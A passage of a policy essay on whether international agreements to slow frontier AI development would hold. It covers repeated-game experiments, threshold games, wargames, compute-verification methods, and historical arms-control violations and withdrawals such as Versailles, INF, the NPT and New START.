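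Unlike the equilibrium condition, this test depends on S, the payoff from complying while the rival advances. If being left behind is a disaster, so that S is −10 instead of 0.6, cooperation is still an equilibrium at 0.32 but becomes risk dominant only at 0.89. A company that values a payoff half as much for each year of delay would pass this test only if its rival could detect cheating and respond within about two months, instead of 15. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a treatment in which the loss from being cheated was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Cooperation was very low in that treatment, even though it could have been an equilibrium.

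The survey also found that cooperation tends to collapse near the end when players know which round is the last. This supports the worry about pauses with a scheduled end, although people usually cooperate longer than the theory of backward unraveling predicts.

### When cheating might be an accident

In most of these experiments, players always knew that a defection was deliberate. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) removed that certainty. Its 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players saw their partner's resulting move but not the intended one. This is more like a training run accidentally exceeding an agreed limit than a monitor misreading a rival's activity.

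People cooperated 32 percent of the time when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, and between 49 and 61 percent when it could. In the treatments where cooperation was most valuable, people cooperated about as often when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen (82 percent) as when it reversed none (78 percent), but less often when it reversed one in eight (59 percent).

A grim trigger strategy, which answers a single defection with permanent punishment, would have done badly in this experiment. Even if two players always meant to cooperate, there was a 23 percent chance in each round that at least one would defect by accident, so the punishment would begin after about four rounds on average. Most people were more patient than that. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13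 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Many retaliated only after two or three defections. The highest-earning strategies were lenient in this way, and many also resumed cooperating after punishing a partner. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one later attempt to reproduce the study, which succeeded.

The players could be patient because they lost only a few points from one betrayal. In a slowdown agreement, waiting for a second violation also lets a deliberate cheat go unpunished the first time. That may be acceptable when the cheat is far from any decisive capability, but when it is close to one, it might need only one violation to get there.

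### A threshold that nobody can locate

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups that had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. The great majority of groups avoided it when they knew where it was, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. But when they didn't know where it was, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

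An example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose each of ten countries can give up as much as 20 units of AI progress, losing 1 per unit, and would lose 80 in a catastrophe. If the countries know that they must give up 150 units in total to prevent the catastrophe, each can give up 15. A country that gave up nothing would save 15 but lose 80, so no country wants to cheat. This is still true if the loss from a catastrophe is equally likely to be 40 or 120, because the expected loss is still 80.

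If the required total could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 8 to all ten countries together but only 0.8 to the country that gives up the unit, which loses 1 by doing so. Each country therefore prefers to leave the sacrifice to others, even though all ten would gain if each gave up 20 units and eliminated the danger.

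If the range narrows to between 130 and 170, each unit given up lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. This reduction is worth 2 to the country that gives up the unit, so restraint is again in its interest. The dividing line in this example is a range 80 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. As they predicted, cooperation was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near the dividing line.

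Threshold experiments have also found that promises become less reliable when groups don't know the threshold. These groups pledge less than they proposed and then contribute less than they pledged, whereas in groups that know the threshold, proposals, pledges and contributions are closely related.

These results are discouraging for AI slowdown agreements, because nobody knows at what capability a system would become uncontrollable. Negotiators can agree on a compute limit, but a party that thinks the danger begins far above it will see little harm in a small violation. On this evidence, research that narrows down where the danger begins would probably help an agreement more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be.

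The comparison isn't exact, though, because in these climate games everyone's contributions add up, whereas in an AI race the most advanced developer may determine the risk alone.

### What wargames can show

Laboratory games leave out most of what negotiators do. In a wargame, people playing governments and companies can bargain, bluff, sign agreements and break them. Facilitators decide what happens as a result.

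Intelligence Rising is a wargame about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) describes it, drawing on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. International agreements and doubts about whether they would hold were recurring themes. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, as one would expect if a follower can steal a leader's work.

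Such games can't reliably forecast how often real agreements would collapse. Suppose agreements collapsed in 12 of 20 sessions. Even if those sessions were a random sample, the true rate of collapse could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. They wouldn't be a random sample, because the designers choose the starting positions and the facilitators judge whether a secret project succeeds or is discovered. If the designers or facilitators make secret projects easy to hide, agreements will collapse more often, and the rate of collapse will mostly reflect that assumption.

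Players may also make different decisions from real leaders. People who volunteer for an AI wargame may worry about catastrophe more than a head of government does, and they lose nothing if the simulated agreement fails. They may also take risks to make the session more interesting. Even experienced officials playing their own jobs would not face the voters, generals or shareholders who limit them in reality.

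Wargames are better at revealing possibilities. A single session can expose a loophole in a draft agreement, or show that two teams understand the same inspection clause differently. It can also reveal moves that a two-choice model excludes, such as a company asking a foreign government for protection. It doesn't show how often such a move would occur, but negotiators can prepare for the move once they know about it.

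Designers could learn more by randomly assigning groups to two versions of the same game. For example, teams might find out about a violation after a month in one version and after a year in the other. If agreements lasted longer in the first version across many sessions, this would be evidence that faster detection helps agreements last under the game's rules, though neither version would show how often real agreements would collapse.

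Language models could play thousands of such sessions cheaply, which would reduce the sampling error. But Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions, so a thousand sessions might only give a precise measurement of one model's behavior.

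## What monitoring could detect, and what it gives away

In Gan's example, an agreement holds if monitoring would produce between 0.032 and 0.056 findings a month about a secret program. A monthly check with a 3 to 5 percent chance of exposing the program would reach that range. Whether real monitoring could do as well depends on what visible traces a secret program leaves and whether states let others look for them.

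Most proposals focus on chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data and algorithms because it needs equipment that inspectors can find and count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, gives inspectors two tasks, checking that declared chips do what their owner claims and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring it. The paper covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, since smaller ones can fall within the margin of error.

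| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | What the buyers do with them | Usable now |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centers | What runs inside, and small sites | Usable now |
| Inspection of data centers | Chips, equipment and staff | The software, unless inspectors may examine it | Usable now, with consent |
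| Checks on what chips compute | Whether chips train models or serve users | Small jobs | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The purpose of a project | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Hard to know in advance | In use now |

### Finding the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

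An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. Counting chips therefore enforces the ban much better than it enforces the approval rule.

States would first have to find the chips that already exist. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes how the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to do this. Most chips sit in giant data centers that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the two countries could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, but this is a judgment that nobody has tested. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's members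 had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Accounting for chips can strengthen an agreement even if it never detects a violation. In Gan's model, a follower using all its computing power catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. With only 1.5 percent of its chips and no way to add more, it would take about 33 months by his equations. The monitoring needed to deter it would then fall from 0.032 findings a month to about 0.012, or one every seven years. The gain is limited because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so 1.5 percent of the chips still allows 12 percent of the speed.

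Satellite images help locate data centers, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement, since finding a building doesn't show what its chips are doing. Private analysts already do some of this work. The LessWrong post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* gives the example of research firm SemiAnalysis's commercial model of AI data centers.

Aarne and Petrie propose overseeing the production of new chips at the factory. Cameras and representatives of each major bloc would watch production, and independent testers would check every security processor. Examiners would also inspect one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. By the same formula, about 380 compromised devices would give a 32 percent chance, the deterrence threshold in Gan's example, and with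 10,000 the sample would almost certainly include one.

These figures give the chance of picking a compromised device, but the examiner still has to recognize that it is compromised. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its intended design among the unsolved research problems.

### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared data center could count the chips, examine the equipment and question employees. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that these simple checks, combined with digital records, would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a run that occupies a whole data center for months. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or serving an old one.

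Inspectors would therefore need to check the computation itself. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and his colleagues work, describes one approach. Data centers keep logs of what their chips do, and inspectors re-run a random part of the work on machines that both sides trust. If the log is false, the results should differ. Power use and data traffic provide a rougher check.

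Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of monitoring: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Features inside the chips could eventually be the most precise, but everyone has to trust the chip's supplier. Some of the external devices could be added to existing chips. They expect that states could get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

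*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* says the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away, though its author has recommended grants to organizations that are building it. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

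### People who know, and findings that convince

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, and states have used both. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. But the required rate of reporting is low. If 500 people know about a secret program and each has a one in 10,000 chance per month of reporting it, they would produce 0.05 findings a month on average, near the top of Gan's range.

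National intelligence agencies could look for every kind of violation without the rival's consent. But third parties can't easily check an agency's claims, so a state may learn about a violation and still be unable to convince its allies.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that several imperfect methods can cover each other's weaknesses. If the methods are independent, their rates of findings add. Six methods that would each produce one finding every 16 years would together produce 0.032 findings a month. They wouldn't be independent if, for example, they all relied on the same sales records. They also have to cover the same violation, since a cheat would choose the least-watched violation.

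Most published estimates give either the share of chips that states could locate or the odds that a sample includes a bad device. Neither is a rate of findings, so we can't yet say whether real monitoring would fall within Gan's range.

False alarms, which Gan's model leaves out, raise the requirement further. Suppose monitoring produces a false alarm every 20 months on average, and a secret program would add genuine alarms at the same rate. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 10 percent should raise it only to about 18 percent after one alarm, and would be unlikely to restart a race on that basis. A real agreement would therefore need a way to follow up on an alarm, such as a right to inspect the suspected site at short notice.

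### Observing chips or locking them

Aarne and Petrie's security processors could either report what chips do or block forbidden training, and neither design always makes an agreement more stable than the other does. As before, mutual compliance is worth 1 and winning a race is worth 1.5, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

Suppose first that the processors only report. If rivals notice quickly, a cheat might have a 60 percent chance of winning the open race that follows. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so the cheat would do better to comply.

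A country that gets past a lock might have a 95 percent chance of winning, because its rivals' chips are still locked. It then expects 1.28, which is more than compliance is worth. Let b be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose that failure leaves the agreement in place but brings a penalty f. The attempt doesn't pay if

1.28b + (1 − b)(1 − f) ≤ 1, or f ≥ 0.28b/(1 − b).

A penalty of 0.03 is enough if b is 10 percent, but it must rise to 0.28 if b is 50 percent. Locking is therefore very stable when both sides trust the locks and a failed attempt has consequences, while observation is safer when they don't trust the locks.

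Locks can also slow the victim's response, because the victim has to unlock its own chips before it can restart. If unlocking takes two months, Gan's example agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If unlocking requires everyone's approval, the cheater can withhold its approval.

### Research leaves fewer traces

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer could match that model after two years while staying within Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations. After three years, the 1.5 percent of chips missing from Plan A's count could do as much as 12 percent could at the start.

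Researchers need some chips for experiments, but they can develop new ideas without a building that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work more practical. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research, but inspectors would miss any algorithm that researchers hadn't yet used in a permitted run.

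Enforcing the ban would require monitoring scientists as well as machines. It could also stop useful work, since the same discovery may make a model cheaper to run and easier to train. Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but narrower rules leave more room for dispute about what they cover.

Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, the two countries instead make their research transparent during the pause, so neither can gain much from an idea that the other hasn't seen. But researchers on a covert project can read the same research. Openness therefore works best when states have accounted for nearly all the chips, while a ban on research depends more on finding the people involved.

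### Why a state might refuse inspection

Inspections can also reveal information that helps a rival attack or spy on the inspected state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. If assuring the rival of compliance takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal they could verify without this risk.

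A state may refuse inspections partly because of a commitment problem, since its rival can't reliably promise to forget what it learns from them. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the state plans to cheat.

Gan's monitoring costs don't include the loss from exposed secrets. After the cost of the minimum monitoring, each country in his example is initially 0.64 better off cooperating than racing, so it would refuse to cooperate if inspections exposed secrets worth more than that to it. If the loss is only 0.3 at that level of monitoring and grows in proportion to monitoring, cooperation ends at about month 10 instead of month 18.9.

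Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in three arms races: Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

In Iraq, inspectors searching for banned weapons sought access to sites used by the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States wanted to remove him. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, calling it a cover for espionage. Later, the two countries could count each other's missile launchers by satellite without admitting inspectors, and the first limits on strategic missiles relied on those satellites.

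This history fits the theory, but a state that plans to cheat can also complain about spying, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether the complaint is sincere. States may also fail to agree because they dispute the terms, as Fearon argued about the early Cold War. The trade-off probably explains some refusals better than others.

Counting AI chips may reveal relatively little, since the largest data centers are hard to hide. But in the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, rivals could use a complete list of data centers to choose targets. Checking what the chips compute is more sensitive, because it could expose model weights, training methods and users' data.

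The leader has more to lose from such leaks. If inspections doubled the rate at which the follower in Gan's model absorbs the leader's knowledge, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about nine. Deterrence would then require 0.043 findings a month instead of 0.032. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement risks leaking sensitive information and would give up the American lead. They accept both drawbacks because they think racing is far more dangerous, but a government that fears catastrophe less might not accept them.

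### Checking without seeing

Engineers hope to avoid this trade-off by checking compliance without revealing the underlying information. The Oxford report suggests a data center that both sides have verified, where computers could examine private records and release only the result. An inspector would learn that a training run stayed within the limit but would not see the model. A zero-knowledge proof goes further, using cryptography to prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For large AI models, however, such proofs still require far more computation than the work they check.

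Random sampling reduces the burden of inspection. If inspectors re-ran one job in every thousand, a violation made up of 1,000 jobs would have a 63 percent chance of appearing in the sample, just as with the compromised devices. Sampling could also expose fewer secrets than a full review. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns against checking too little, because its author expects that verifying only totals, such as the computation used in training, won't be enough.

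All these methods need equipment that both sides trust, and either side may suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design the equipment together and justify each choice. If that fails, each side could build its own security processor for the device, which would shut down whenever the two processors gave different results. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, though both would still have to trust the enclosure around them. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication could be affordable even if it raised the overhead from 5 to 10 percent.

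Rivals have worked together on monitoring equipment before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments signed a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, but they did not ratify it until 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it. AI developers may have much less time, which is a reason to start testing AI monitoring equipment before anyone has agreed on a slowdown.

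## Cheating and withdrawal in arms limitation treaties

Monitoring deters cheating only if governments act on the violations they find. France and Britain knew a good deal about Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s and did little to stop it. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program for about ten years and lost it soon after inspectors found it.

The table compares four secret violations, four open exits, and New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026.

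| Case | What the agreement limited | How others watched | Time unseen, or notice given | Response | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany**, Versailles Treaty (1919) | Size of the army; no tanks, submarines or air force | Allied inspectors until 1927 | Partly known within a few years; open from 1935 | Protests, then a naval deal with Britain | Large, until defeat in 1945 |
| **Soviet Union**, Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | National intelligence only | About 15 years until firm evidence | Private pressure, then site visits | No clear one |
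| **Iraq**, Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons | Inspections of declared sites | About 10 years | Inspectors dismantled the program after a war | None |
| **Russia**, INF Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | About 5 years from first tests to first US objection | Six years of complaints, then US withdrawal | A new missile |
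| **Japan**, naval treaties (1922, 1930) | Number and size of warships | Published figures and naval attachés | Two years' notice | American and British shipbuilding | A few years |
| **Soviet Union**, test moratorium (1958–61) | Nuclear tests | Distant sensors | About two days' notice | US tests, first underground and later in the air | Several months |
| **United States**, ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses | Satellites | Six months' notice | Russia dropped another treaty and built new weapons | Small |
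| **North Korea**, Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons | Inspectors until 2002 | One day, by its own count | Talks and sanctions | A nuclear arsenal |
| **United States and Russia**, New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections until 2020, then intelligence | Expiry date known in advance | No replacement by December 2026 | Too early to tell |

### Violations that others knew about

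The Versailles Treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men. Germany trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach, and had a front company in the Netherlands design its submarines. In December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the German army's Soviet connections, and a former chancellor denounced them in parliament. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors the following month.

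In March 1935, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would raise an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned this, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent as large as Britain's. Britain had decided that a limited violation was better than a confrontation. In the earlier models' terms, S exceeded R, so the threat to respond wasn't believable. The eventual response was a world war that would probably have been much less destructive if fought ten years earlier.

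Russia's violation of the INF Treaty shows how a country can use permitted tests to hide a violation. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could look lawful, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

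The United States complained privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but NATO did not formally back the finding until December 2018. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far and accused the United States of its own violations. Meanwhile, Russia had begun deploying the missile. The American threat to leave the treaty was weak because leaving would also free Russia to build as many such missiles as it liked, and the United States had no immediate plans to match them.

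The violation also affected other agreements. The Atlantic Council notes that the Obama administration had accepted New START without new limits on shorter-range nuclear forces, relying partly on the INF Treaty's ban.

### Programs that nobody could see

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon began a large secret program, partly because its officials believed the United States was also cheating. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and American officials who suspected a weapons program couldn't prove it. Firm evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain.

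At its peak, the program employed tens of thousands of people. If it averaged 15,000 over 15 years, it produced one decisive insider report in 2.7 million person-months. The previous section's example assumed that each person had a one in 10,000 chance per month of reporting a secret program, which is 270 times the Soviet rate. At the Soviet rate, a secret project with 500 staff would produce one report every 450 years on average.

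Few workers in an AI company face anything like Soviet controls on travel and speech, so this is close to a worst case. Still, whistleblowers may protect one side of an agreement much better than the other, because a secret project in an open society might leak within months while its rival's stayed hidden for years.

The program doesn't seem to have given the Soviet Union a lasting advantage. A secret weapon can't deter anyone, and using it could have brought nuclear retaliation. Secret AI progress could be more useful, because a developer can use a model to build better models or attack computer networks while keeping the model secret.

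Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology (Lee and Nacht, 2020). Iraq was subject to inspections, but only at sites it had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at a complex that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no right to enter.

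Inspectors discovered the scale of Iraq's nuclear weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War, when a United Nations resolution gave them much wider access. One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used giant electromagnets, a technique from the 1940s. Western experts considered it obsolete, and those looking for the most efficient route to a bomb had overlooked it. Inspectors who monitor only the largest training runs under an AI agreement could similarly miss a slower method that uses less equipment.

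Iraq gained nothing from its secret nuclear program, but this was partly luck, because it was probably only a few years from a bomb when it invaded Kuwait and provoked a war. Safeguards hadn't exposed the program, so states adopted a protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites.

### Leaving openly

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 their government gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The United States had plenty of warning, but its navy was still below the treaty limits after years of low spending.

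Leaving the naval treaties gave Japan a head start. By December 1941, it had ten aircraft carriers, compared with three American ones in the Pacific. But the American shipbuilding industry was so much larger that Japan lost this advantage within about two years and could not have won a long shipbuilding race.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, but this moratorium had no treaty or notice period. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

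The United States conducted an underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but didn't resume testing weapons in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret while the moratorium was still in force. A party that withdraws openly may therefore have already prepared in secret, giving it a larger head start than the notice period suggests. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

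The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because the treaty limited both sides' missile defenses and it wanted to defend itself against smaller countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal was not based on an accusation of cheating. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims in arms negotiations, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM talks. A party that signed partly for advantage has less reason to stay once the advantage is gone.

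One day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia responded by abandoning START II, a long-range weapons treaty that had never come into force. It still agreed to a looser treaty on warheads, but later presented several new weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. The dispute continued long after both treaties had ended. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* notes that some Russian officials have suggested new defenses could affect Russia's willingness to keep limits on its missiles.

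The ABM Treaty had earlier survived a serious Soviet violation. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely spend six years protesting because one unfinished radar could not provide a national missile defense.

North Korea had more to gain from delay. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of the period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

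The other parties thus had almost four years to respond, but a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery. They chose talks and sanctions, which failed. Stopping the program is far more dangerous now than it was in 2003. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

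States leave treaties of all kinds fairly often. In *Exiting Treaties*, Laurence Helfer (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. He argues that a right to leave can make states willing to accept deeper commitments, because they can get out if the agreement turns out badly. It also makes their promises less reliable. A long notice period would ease this trade-off if the departing party kept to the limits during it, which only monitoring can show.

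### New START and what followed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each side could make up to 18 inspections a year until the pandemic halted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data.

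Monitoring became less precise but did not end. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials, using satellites and other national intelligence, judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, they could still rule out a large violation with high confidence. A few extra warheads make little difference when each side has more than a thousand, so the agreement could tolerate this uncertainty.

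In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

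This is the same conditional promise as in the repeated games, but the United States never publicly accepted it. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department denied that there was a "gentlemen's agreement", according to the news report *State Department Official*. In November, the CSTO, a military alliance led by Russia, expressed regret that nobody had implemented Putin's proposal, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At most, the two countries had a tacit understanding, with no inspections or means of enforcement.

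The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed nuclear arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add another 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Doubling the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles would take longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds to its bombers. Each deployed arsenal could nearly double, although the Federation thinks a maximum expansion is highly unlikely.

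A limit can be worth keeping even with a rival that might cheat, if the rival would gain more from its removal. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could add warheads very quickly, according to Breaking Defense (2026). She wanted to extend the limits for a year to stop Russia from "sprinting away". Weaver (2026) takes the other side in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, saying that Russia has violated at least nine arms control agreements since Putin first became president. That record is a good reason to doubt an unverified promise, but an American buildup would also free Russia to exceed the limits.

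New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A country could therefore load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers without changing its official total. The treaty also did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or any of China's, and the Trump administration wants a new agreement to cover both.

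China says Russia and the United States must cut their arsenals first. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and even 1,000 would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. The three countries face the same disagreement as a leader and a follower in AI, because equal limits, proportional limits and a freeze would each favor a different party.

In October, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States on the subject, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries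 to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The wider relationship between the parties mattered at least as much as the weapons. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Most formal models of an AI slowdown leave out exits caused by disputes outside the agreement. The United States and China could both benefit from a slowdown and still abandon it over a dispute about Taiwan.

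### Agreements that lasted

Other agreements have held for decades. The Rush–Bagot Agreement of 1817 restricted British and American warships on the Great Lakes and is still in force. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases on the continent and lets its main parties inspect each other's stations. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

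These successes required less restraint than they might seem to. Britain and the United States had less and less reason to fight over Canada, and no country had a major military base in Antarctica to give up. The test ban let its parties keep testing underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union conducted more tests than they had before 1963.

START I, which lasted from 1994 to 2009, required deep cuts in long-range nuclear forces and had extensive inspections. But the Soviet Union had collapsed before the treaty took effect, and Russia could no longer afford to maintain its old arsenal. The Washington Naval Treaty, which lasted 14 years, is a better example of restraint because the United States and Britain scrapped or canceled battleships they could have kept.

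### Why high compliance proves little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explained this pattern by arguing that states tend to sign agreements that require little more than they already planned to do, and then comply with them. High compliance may therefore reflect a shallow treaty rather than a change in behavior.

Suppose two states each plan to build 100 missiles, and each gains 1 for every missile its rival gives up. If a state gives up x missiles itself, it loses x²/100, because it starts with the least useful ones. If both comply, each gains

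x − x²/100.

A state that cheats without being discovered gains x. If its rival discovers the violation in time and returns to building, it gains nothing. Using the detection threshold from the models of secret defection, complying is at least as good when the chance of discovery is at least

(x²/100) / x = x/100.

| Missiles each side gives up | Gain to each side | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
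| 5 | 4.75 | 5% |
| 30 | 21 | 30% |
| 50 | 25 | 50% |

Both sides would do best to give up 50 missiles. But if monitoring has only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, they can't rely on each other to give up more than 30. If the chance is 5 percent, they might sign a treaty to cut five missiles and comply with it fully. Their compliance would be no evidence that the same monitoring could support a cut of 50.

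An agreement to slow frontier AI would be deep if it made companies delay models they were otherwise ready to build. A limit slightly below their planned pace would be much easier to keep, and good compliance with it could give false confidence that companies would also comply with a stricter limit.

The known violations are also a biased sample. The table leaves out cheating that nobody ever discovered, so the average time to discovery among known cases is probably too short. On the other hand, historians write more about famous collapses than about uneventful treaties, so these cases can't show how often agreements fail.

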